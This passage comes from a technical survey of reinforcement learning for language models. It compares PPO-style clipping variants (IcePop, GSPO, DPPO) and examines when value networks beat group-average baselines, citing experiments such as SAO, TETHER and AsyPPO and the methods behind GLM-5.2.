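and $\hat{A}$ is the response's reward minus its group's average. One range now covers both the engine mismatch and the change due to learning.

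This mask is much looser than PPO's clip, but it applies to both high and low ratios regardless of the advantage's sign. If a token has a ratio of 6 and a negative advantage, PPO keeps its gradient, at six times the normal strength, to bring the probability back down. INTELLECT-3 discards that token because such extreme ratios make the updates noisy. It also discards a whole response if any token's ratio falls below 0.00001. Prime Intellect considered the masking critical, since runs without a correction could crash after several days. INTELLECT-3's training also used responses from policies up to eight steps old, so $k$ reflects changes in the policy as well as rounding.

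In May 2026, IcePop's developers, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026), reported that its mask removed fewer tokens as training went on, even though the gap between the engines kept growing. Results were also sensitive to the chosen range. A fixed range removes too many rare tokens because their ratios are naturally noisier. Their replacement, KPop, measures the KL divergence between the two engines after grouping all tokens except the sampled one into a single outcome.

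### GSPO: one ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, changed the unit of clipping instead. They work on Alibaba's Qwen models and are a different group from the PPO-max team. In their view, the probability ratio of one sampled token says too little about how the whole distribution has changed. It mostly adds noise, which builds up over long responses. Since the reward belongs to the whole response, they argue, the ratio should too. GSPO uses

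$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The clip then keeps or drops the response as a whole.

Averaging brings the ratios much closer to 1, so the limits are 0.9997 and 1.0004. They still allow large changes in the probability of a long response. A 1,000-token response reaches the upper limit when it has become 1.49 times as likely, and a 10,000-token response when it has become about 55 times as likely.

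The team tested GSPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, against GRPO with carefully tuned clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.27. GSPO clipped about 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did, yet it learned faster. Each gradient update changed about 10 percent of the experts used for the same response, which made token ratios jump. Unlike GSPO, GRPO trained properly only when the program recorded the old policy's experts and reused them. The team also expects GSPO to tolerate differences between the training and inference engines, so that probabilities would not need to be recomputed. That tolerance depends on response length. If one token's probability triples, $s$ rises by 0.0011 in a 1,000-token response, enough to pass the upper limit, but by only 0.0001 in a 10,000-token one.

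GSPO's success is better established than the reason for it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) kept the clipping of whole responses but stopped multiplying the gradient by $s$. The training curves with and without the multiplication mostly overlapped, which suggests that the benefit comes from the clipping. This makes sense with limits like Alibaba's, because a response near them has a ratio of almost 1, so multiplying by it changes almost nothing. GSPO is also not always stable. In Prime Intellect's early tests with responses up to eight steps old, the reward collapsed.

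### Is the clip a good trust region?

The clip is a substitute for a trust region that takes little compute. A trust region is the area around the old policy where an update that looks like an improvement can be relied on to be one. Trust-region theory measures how far the whole distribution over next tokens has moved, for example by total variation. This is half the sum of the absolute changes in the tokens' probabilities, which equals the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. PPO's clip uses only the ratio of new to old probability for the token the policy sampled.

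Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that clipping by the probability ratio works poorly for large vocabularies. PPO clips a token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 because its ratio is 100, although its probability has changed by only 0.0099. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is a much larger change, 0.19, but PPO does not clip it because the ratio is 0.81. Their method, DPPO, keeps PPO's rule of stopping only updates that move further from the old policy, but decides when to stop them by how much probability has moved. In its simplest form, it measures the change in the sampled token's probability. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

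Their theory does not by itself show that DPPO is safe, so the case for it rests on experiments. For a response of $T$ tokens with rewards between −1 and 1, one of their bounds on the improvement subtracts $2T(T-1)D^2$, where $D$ is the largest total variation at any token. With 1,000 tokens and a $D$ of 0.01, this is about 200, while the reward can increase by at most 2.

The first set used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100 percent.

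| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| No trust region | Mismatch grew and training collapsed |
| PPO-style clip measured from recomputed probabilities | Collapsed |
| DPPO measured from the inference engine's probabilities | Stable, almost perfect reward |
| DPPO measured from recomputed probabilities | Collapsed |
| Only blocking tokens with negative advantages whose probability had fallen by 0.5 or more | Stable |
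| The same with a threshold of 0.8 | Collapsed |

At most 0.5 percent of updates lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5, yet blocking them prevented the collapse. Qi and colleagues suspect that penalizing a token to which the model assigns a high probability damages what it has learned. Measuring changes from the inference engine's probabilities also reduces the computation needed for training by about a quarter, because those probabilities don't have to be recomputed. Truncated importance sampling made training collapse sooner, although other groups use it to prevent collapse. Qi and colleagues think it gives rare tokens too little weight.

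They then tested the clip on a 1.7-billion-parameter model with DAPO's data. Removing both clip limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made learning much faster. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but sped up learning slightly. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but then entropy collapsed. The collapse supports the DAPO team's expectation that loosening the lower limit is harmful by itself, but loosening it helped when the upper limit was also loosened.

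In larger runs on several Qwen models, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with DAPO's clip limits and remained stable where the other methods often did not. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, it did better without rollout routing replay than the other methods did with it. DPPO also reached higher rewards than GRPO with a learned reward model. Higher rewards alone could reflect over-optimization, but one of the models also had a length-corrected win rate of 81 percent on AlpacaEval.

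Other 2026 proposals respond to the same criticism. *BandPO* (2026) keeps the clip but makes its limits depend on the token's probability. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) replaces the clip with a limit on the variance of the ratios, so that no token loses its gradient entirely.

### How much of PPO's objective is left

All the methods in the table multiply an advantage by a probability ratio and stop some updates. They differ in what the ratio compares and when the gradient becomes zero.

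| Method | Ratio | When the gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | One token, current policy to old policy | Past 0.8 or 1.2, in the direction the advantage favors |
| DAPO | Same | Past 0.8 or 1.28, in that direction |
| GSPO | Whole response, averaged per token | Past 0.9997 or 1.0004, in that direction |
| DPPO | One token, training engine to inference engine | Too much probability moved, in that direction |
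| INTELLECT-3 | Same as DPPO | Outside 0.5 to 5, in either direction |

DAPO changes one number in PPO's objective, along with how the loss is averaged and where the advantages come from. DPPO keeps the clip's logic but replaces its measure of distance. INTELLECT-3 keeps the ratio and the advantage but drops the minimum, which allowed PPO to correct a token whose probability had moved the wrong way.

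The name "PPO" has become ambiguous as a result. Qi and colleagues define PPO by its clip, which makes GRPO a kind of PPO. Wei and colleagues use the name for training with a value network and GAE. In their experiments, both PPO and GRPO replace the clip with INTELLECT-3's mask, with the same limits of 0.5 and 5.

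## Value networks against group averages in 2026

GRPO became popular for training models on math problems, where a rollout is one piece of text. In 2026, developers increasingly used reinforcement learning to train agents, which are models that work on a task over many turns by running commands and reading the output. This made the value network attractive again, and several groups tested when it is worth the extra compute and memory.

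### Why long agent tasks renewed interest

Agent rollouts take a lot of time and computation. In *Li²SAO* (2026), a method for training coding agents, each attempt runs in its own isolated software environment for up to 300 turns and an hour. In a test in *PEARL* (2026), a system for speeding up agent training, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to fix software bugs. Producing rollouts took 81.8 percent of the running time, even though it had four times as many GPUs as training did.

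Group averages work poorly for such rollouts. With 128 rollouts in groups of 16, GRPO covers only 8 tasks per update, while PPO can cover 128. GRPO also has to wait for the slowest rollout in a group before it can use the others. Many agent recipes train asynchronously, updating the policy while other rollouts are still running, so the rollouts that finished early come from an outdated policy by the time GRPO can use them.

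The single reward at the end also covers more decisions. An agent might take 30 turns to repair a program and receive a single pass-or-fail result. GRPO gives the same advantage to the command that fixed the fault and to every irrelevant command before it. A value network could in principle detect where the attempt started to go well.

### Noise and alignment

Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same mask in place of PPO's clip, so the runs compare how the two methods estimate advantages.

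They explain the results through the direction of the gradient, because common optimizers such as AdamW largely ignore its length. An estimator's alignment, $c$, is the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true policy gradient. A value of 1 means that they point the same way. Its noise scale, $\nu$, is the variance of the gradient from one rollout, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. With $B$ rollouts in a batch, the expected cosine between the batch's gradient and the true one is approximately

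$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

Bootstrapping usually lowers $\nu$, but errors in the value network change the direction of the average gradient, moving it away from the true one and lowering $c$. A larger batch reduces the noise term $\nu/B$ but cannot correct this error in direction, so $c$ stays the same.

Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, and GRPO without division by the standard deviation has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 400.

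| Batch size | Expected cosine, PPO | Expected cosine, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 433 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 4,096 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

PPO's gradient estimate is better aligned with the true gradient than GRPO's in batches of fewer than 433 rollouts, and GRPO's is better aligned in larger batches. With less bootstrapping, PPO's alignment would be closer to 1, and GRPO would overtake it at a larger batch size, or not at all.

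Longer tasks should also delay the crossover. Each action adds its own random term to the gradient, and the same final reward multiplies all these terms. Wei and colleagues prove that for rewards between 0 and 1, the gradient's variance grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. This is only an upper limit, so they also measured the noise.

The experiments used two simulated control tasks: swinging up a pendulum and making a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah run. The networks were small enough that the true gradient could be estimated from about two million rollouts. The formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum. GRPO's noise scale on HalfCheetah rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes lengthened from 5 to 200 actions. PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO on this task. Its noise was lower than GRPO's in only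 66 of 90 comparisons, so a value network does not guarantee a less noisy gradient.

The training results mostly followed the same pattern. On the pendulum, GRPO outperformed heavily bootstrapped PPO at every batch size when episodes had 5 actions. With 25 actions, it needed batches of 256 to do so, and with 200 actions, it needed batches of 65,536.

In these tasks, PPO without bootstrapping (λ = 1) scored almost the same as lightly bootstrapped PPO, which still outscored GRPO on the longest HalfCheetah episodes at the largest batch size tested. A value network can therefore be useful purely as a baseline. The value network in these tests had an advantage, though, because its input included the reward accumulated so far, which the policy did not see.

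### The language model runs

Wei and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 mathematics problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. They also trained Qwen3.5-4B on terminal tasks, in which it ran commands in a sandbox for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. Hidden tests on the final state of the sandbox determined the reward.

PPO used VAPO's length-adaptive λ with α set to 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, where a larger α means less bootstrapping. The table shows average scores in percent on five math benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks.

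| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Math, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Math, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Math, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Math, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Math, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
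| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best PPO version led GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 points at 16. On terminal tasks, it led by 4.7 points at a batch size of 128 and by 5.9 at 512, but at 2,048 all three methods were within 0.6 points of one another. Only the heavily bootstrapped PPO fell clearly behind in large batches, as expected from the account of noise and alignment.

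This fits Open-Reasoner-Zero's near-tie with DeepSeek's GRPO run, since its PPO batches held 8,192 responses.

The terminal results come from one training run per entry. The published error bars measure only how much scores varied between evaluations of the same trained model, not between training runs. The two PPO versions swapped ranks between batch sizes of 128 and 512, which suggests that gaps of one or two points mean little. GRPO's deficit is harder to attribute to chance, because GRPO trailed both versions at both sizes.

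GRPO might have done better at small batch sizes with DAPO's filter, which replaces groups whose rollouts all earn the same reward. The program dropped such terminal groups without replacing them, and at a batch size of 128 there were only 8 groups to begin with. Replacing them would have required more rollouts, however, which take the most compute.

Wei and colleagues also used the same policy learning rate at every batch size and tried only one small starting model for each kind of task. The batch sizes at which GRPO caught up are therefore specific to these setups.

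### When the extra network pays for itself

A value network takes compute to train, so the team also compared estimated GPU time. On terminal tasks, PPO with batches of 128 scored slightly higher than GRPO with batches of 512, and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. PPO needed a quarter as many rollouts, and generating rollouts accounted for about 80 percent of GRPO's GPU time.

The 91 hours do not include the roughly 50 GPU-hours spent training the value network before PPO began. All the terminal PPO runs shared that network, but even counting all 50 hours toward this run would bring its total to 141, less than half of GRPO's. The estimates also leave out time on the processors that ran the sandboxes, which would rise with the number of rollouts.

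At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 percent less compute. PPO's value network no longer reduced the number of rollouts needed, but it still had to be trained. On these results, a value network is worth having when a developer can use only small batches, though what counts as small depends on the task.

### Training on one rollout per prompt

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, removed groups. Their method, SAO, generates one rollout per prompt and makes it available for training as soon as it finishes. The work comes from Tsinghua University, and the two lead authors did it as interns at Z.ai, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models.

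Without a group average, the value network has to supply the whole baseline. Hou and colleagues pretrained it on more data than usual and updated it twice for every policy update, so it could keep up with the changing policy. They also froze its attention layers, which look up information in earlier parts of the text, because most of the network's unusually large gradients came from those layers.

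SAO also changes how GAE handles text that the agent did not write. If a command prints 2,000 tokens of test results, ordinary GAE compares value predictions at each of those tokens, although the policy chose none of them. SAO instead goes directly from the last token of the command to the first token of the agent's next turn. If the predicted chance of success is 0.5 at the end of the command and 0.2 after the agent has seen the results, the one-step error is −0.3. That error still includes the environment's randomness, but the weight of later rewards no longer shrinks with every token the command prints.

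The policy update uses a mask like INTELLECT-3's. The table gives the results in percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The model could run Python code on the math tests, and SWE-bench Verified measures how well it fixes real software bugs.

| | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | IMOAnswerBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 23.0 |
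| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 55.8 | – |
| GRPO with SAO's mask | 93.5 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 27.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 74.0 | 29.8 |

Most of SAO's lead over ordinary GRPO came from the mask. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and the table shows its scores from before that. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, and SAO leads there by about 3 to 4 points. Both used batches of 128, and Wei and colleagues also found an advantage for PPO on agent tasks at that size.

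Simpler baselines did not work as well. When the team replaced the value network with the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt, the model scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2025, slightly below its starting score. Assigning one value to each turn instead of each token also lowered the score, from 89.8 to at most 87.3 percent after 400 steps.

How the value network was trained also affected accuracy. Using one value update per policy update lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on AIME 2025 and 5.0 on BeyondAIME. Training the attention layers as well lowered AIME 2025 accuracy by 6.7 points but BeyondAIME accuracy by only 0.3.

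### Showing the value network the answer

Developers discard the value network after training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. *Le Critique*, from Mistral AI and the Quebec research institute Mila, calls such a network a privileged value function. For example, the value network might receive the reference solution to a problem, while the policy receives only the question.

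This does not bias the policy gradient at λ = 1, provided the extra information does not depend on the next token. A fixed reference answer meets that condition, but the result of running the response's finished program does not, because it depends on tokens the policy has yet to choose.

The researchers tested the idea on a 4-billion-parameter model that filled in Sudoku puzzles one cell at a time. To judge a half-finished grid, an ordinary value network has to determine whether a valid solution is still possible, which amounts to solving much of the puzzle. A value network that is given the solved grid only has to compare the two. Training went worse with the ordinary network than with a group average, but it went better than with a group average when the network was given the solved grid.

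Privileged information also helped on a mixture of short reasoning puzzles and on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs. The program task had no reference answer, so the value network instead received the other three responses in the group and their rewards. With this information, it beat both the group average and the ordinary value network.

The evidence in mathematics is mixed. When Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 problems, showing the value network the reference answers improved training speed and accuracy on AIME 2025. When they trained on a small set of 1,460 problems, showing it the answers made accuracy on AIME 2025 rise faster but peak and decline earlier, a sign of overfitting.

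Wei and colleagues gave all their language-model value networks hidden information: the answer and a worked solution for mathematics, and the grading tests and target state for terminal tasks. When they repeated the math runs for α = 1.5 without this information, the average test score changed by at most 0.3 points. The network with the information predicted rewards much better at the last token, where its explained variance was 0.97, compared with 0.53 for the network without it, but the two were almost identical near the start of a response. The better predictions may have helped so little because few decisions remain by the end of a response.

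The terminal tasks, where PPO's lead was largest, had no such test, so part of that lead could depend on having grading tests and a target state to show the value network.

### Bounded predictions and unscaled advantages

Qi and colleagues looked for faults in the usual way of training value networks. Their method, Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO), combines DPPO, their earlier replacement for PPO's clip, with a separate λ for each network and VAPO's length-adaptive λ, and adds two new changes.

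One keeps the value network's predictions within the possible range of rewards. If the reward is 0 or 1, an expected reward of 1.4 makes no sense, but an ordinary value head can predict it. BPCO passes the head's output $z$ through

$$V = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z,$$

which turns 0 into 0.5, 1 into 0.75 and 10 into 0.97. *Le Critique* also keeps predictions between 0 and 1, by training the value head as a classifier of success and failure.

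The other change is to stop whitening the advantages. As a policy gets close to solving every problem, its advantages should shrink toward zero, and so should its updates. Whitening prevents this. Suppose every response in a batch is correct, and half the tokens have an advantage of 0.01 and the other half 0.03. Whitening turns these into −1 and +1. PPO would then strongly discourage half the tokens of correct answers because of tiny differences in the value predictions.

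On the small set of problems, unbounded predictions made training unstable, and whitening lowered accuracy on AIME 2025. On the larger set, bounding the predictions still helped, but dropping whitening brought only a modest gain. Qi and colleagues think the gain was modest because the policy was still far from solving all the problems.

With the same number of rollouts and the same DPPO objective, BPCO did better than Dr. GRPO, which uses group averages, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The two did about equally well on its base version. When another language model graded open-ended responses against a list of criteria, BPCO learned faster, but the group method eventually reached about the same reward. These comparisons do not count the compute and memory that the value network used.

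Wei and colleagues whitened PPO's advantages and did not bound its value predictions, so PPO might have done somewhat better in their runs if they had used BPCO's changes.

### Mixing the two baselines

A value network is least reliable at the start of training, when a group average already works. The researchers behind *Le Critique* therefore also proposed TETHER, which uses the baseline

$$b = (1 - w)\,b_{\text{group}} + w\,V,$$

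where $b_{\text{group}}$ is the average reward of the other responses to the prompt and $V$ the value prediction. If these are 0.5 and 0.8 and the weight $w$ is 0.4, the baseline is 0.62.

The weight $w$ starts at 0. After each batch, the program finds the weight that would have best predicted the batch's rewards and moves $w$ a little toward it. The new weight applies only from the next batch on, so a response's own reward never affects its baseline.

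TETHER outperformed an ordinary value network on all four tasks. It beat the group average on the reasoning puzzles and formal mathematical proofs, matched it on the program task and did slightly worse on Sudoku. Oddly, the value network received its largest weight on Sudoku, where it had performed worst on its own. The researchers suspect that relying only on poor early predictions slows the policy's learning, and that the policy never fully catches up. TETHER avoids this by starting from the group average, but as a result it cannot train on single rollouts.

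In *Le Critique*, runs with a value network used 50 to 100 percent more GPUs than runs with a group average, depending on the task, partly because the system kept separate copies of the value network for training and for making predictions. *Le Critique* matched the number of rollouts but not the compute, and repeated each run only two or three times.

### Smaller value networks

InstructGPT's value network was much smaller than its largest policy, but most later recipes made the two the same size. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, returned to small value networks for reasoning training. (This is a different group from the one that proposed Dr. GRPO.)

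A single value network with 1.7 billion parameters could guide a policy with 8 billion parameters but not one with 14 billion. The larger policy required either a single 4-billion-parameter value network or the averaged predictions of two 1.7-billion-parameter networks.

Averaging helps only if the two networks make different mistakes. Both start from the same pretrained model, so training them on the same data would make them nearly identical. The team therefore split the responses to each prompt into two halves and trained each network on one half. Both networks still train on every prompt, but with different responses and rewards. Using more than two networks brought little further improvement.

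The method, AsyPPO, also uses the disagreement between the two networks. Its policy update skips the 20 percent of tokens on which they agree most, on the theory that little is left to learn from them. It also excludes the 20 percent on which they disagree most from the entropy bonus. Many of these are filler words, and varying them would not improve the reasoning.

A 14-billion-parameter policy trained using AsyPPO with two 4-billion-parameter value networks scored about 3 points higher on four math benchmarks than with GRPO. AsyPPO used about 20 percent less peak memory than PPO with a full-size value network and saved about 20 seconds per step. Larger value networks still gave better results, so its developers recommend using the largest that fits in memory. AsyPPO needs several responses per prompt to divide between its networks and worked best with 32, so it is poorly suited to resource-intensive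 agent rollouts.

### What open-weight developers use

Z.ai is the clearest case of a leading developer returning to value networks. In June 2026, it released GLM-5.2, a model for long tasks that can read up to a million tokens at once (*GLM-5.2*, 2026). Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* ranks the GLM models and Moonshot AI's Kimi models as the open-weight models that AI researchers like best.

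Hou and colleagues report that Z.ai used SAO to train GLM-5.2 on agent tasks. The model has 750 billion parameters, with 40 billion active for each token. DeepLearning.AI's article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* adds that earlier GLM models had used GRPO. The tasks for GLM-5.2 were so long that Z.ai divided each attempt into pieces. Two attempts at the same task may produce different numbers of pieces, each starting from a different point, so there is no obvious group of rollouts to average over. A value network can score each piece separately.

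SemiAnalysis lists SAO among the techniques behind both GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3, so Z.ai seems to have kept the value network. Z.ai has also released slime, the reinforcement learning library that the GLM team uses, according to the company's *GLM-5* repository. But the published comparisons by Hou and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter model, so they do not show how much SAO contributed to GLM-5.2.

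Other developers of open models have relied on group averages. Alibaba used GSPO for its Qwen models, according to Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 with a group average even though it was an agent model trained asynchronously. Prime Intellect's public training library now has an extension for value networks, but it comes from *Le Critique* and was built for that paper's experiments.
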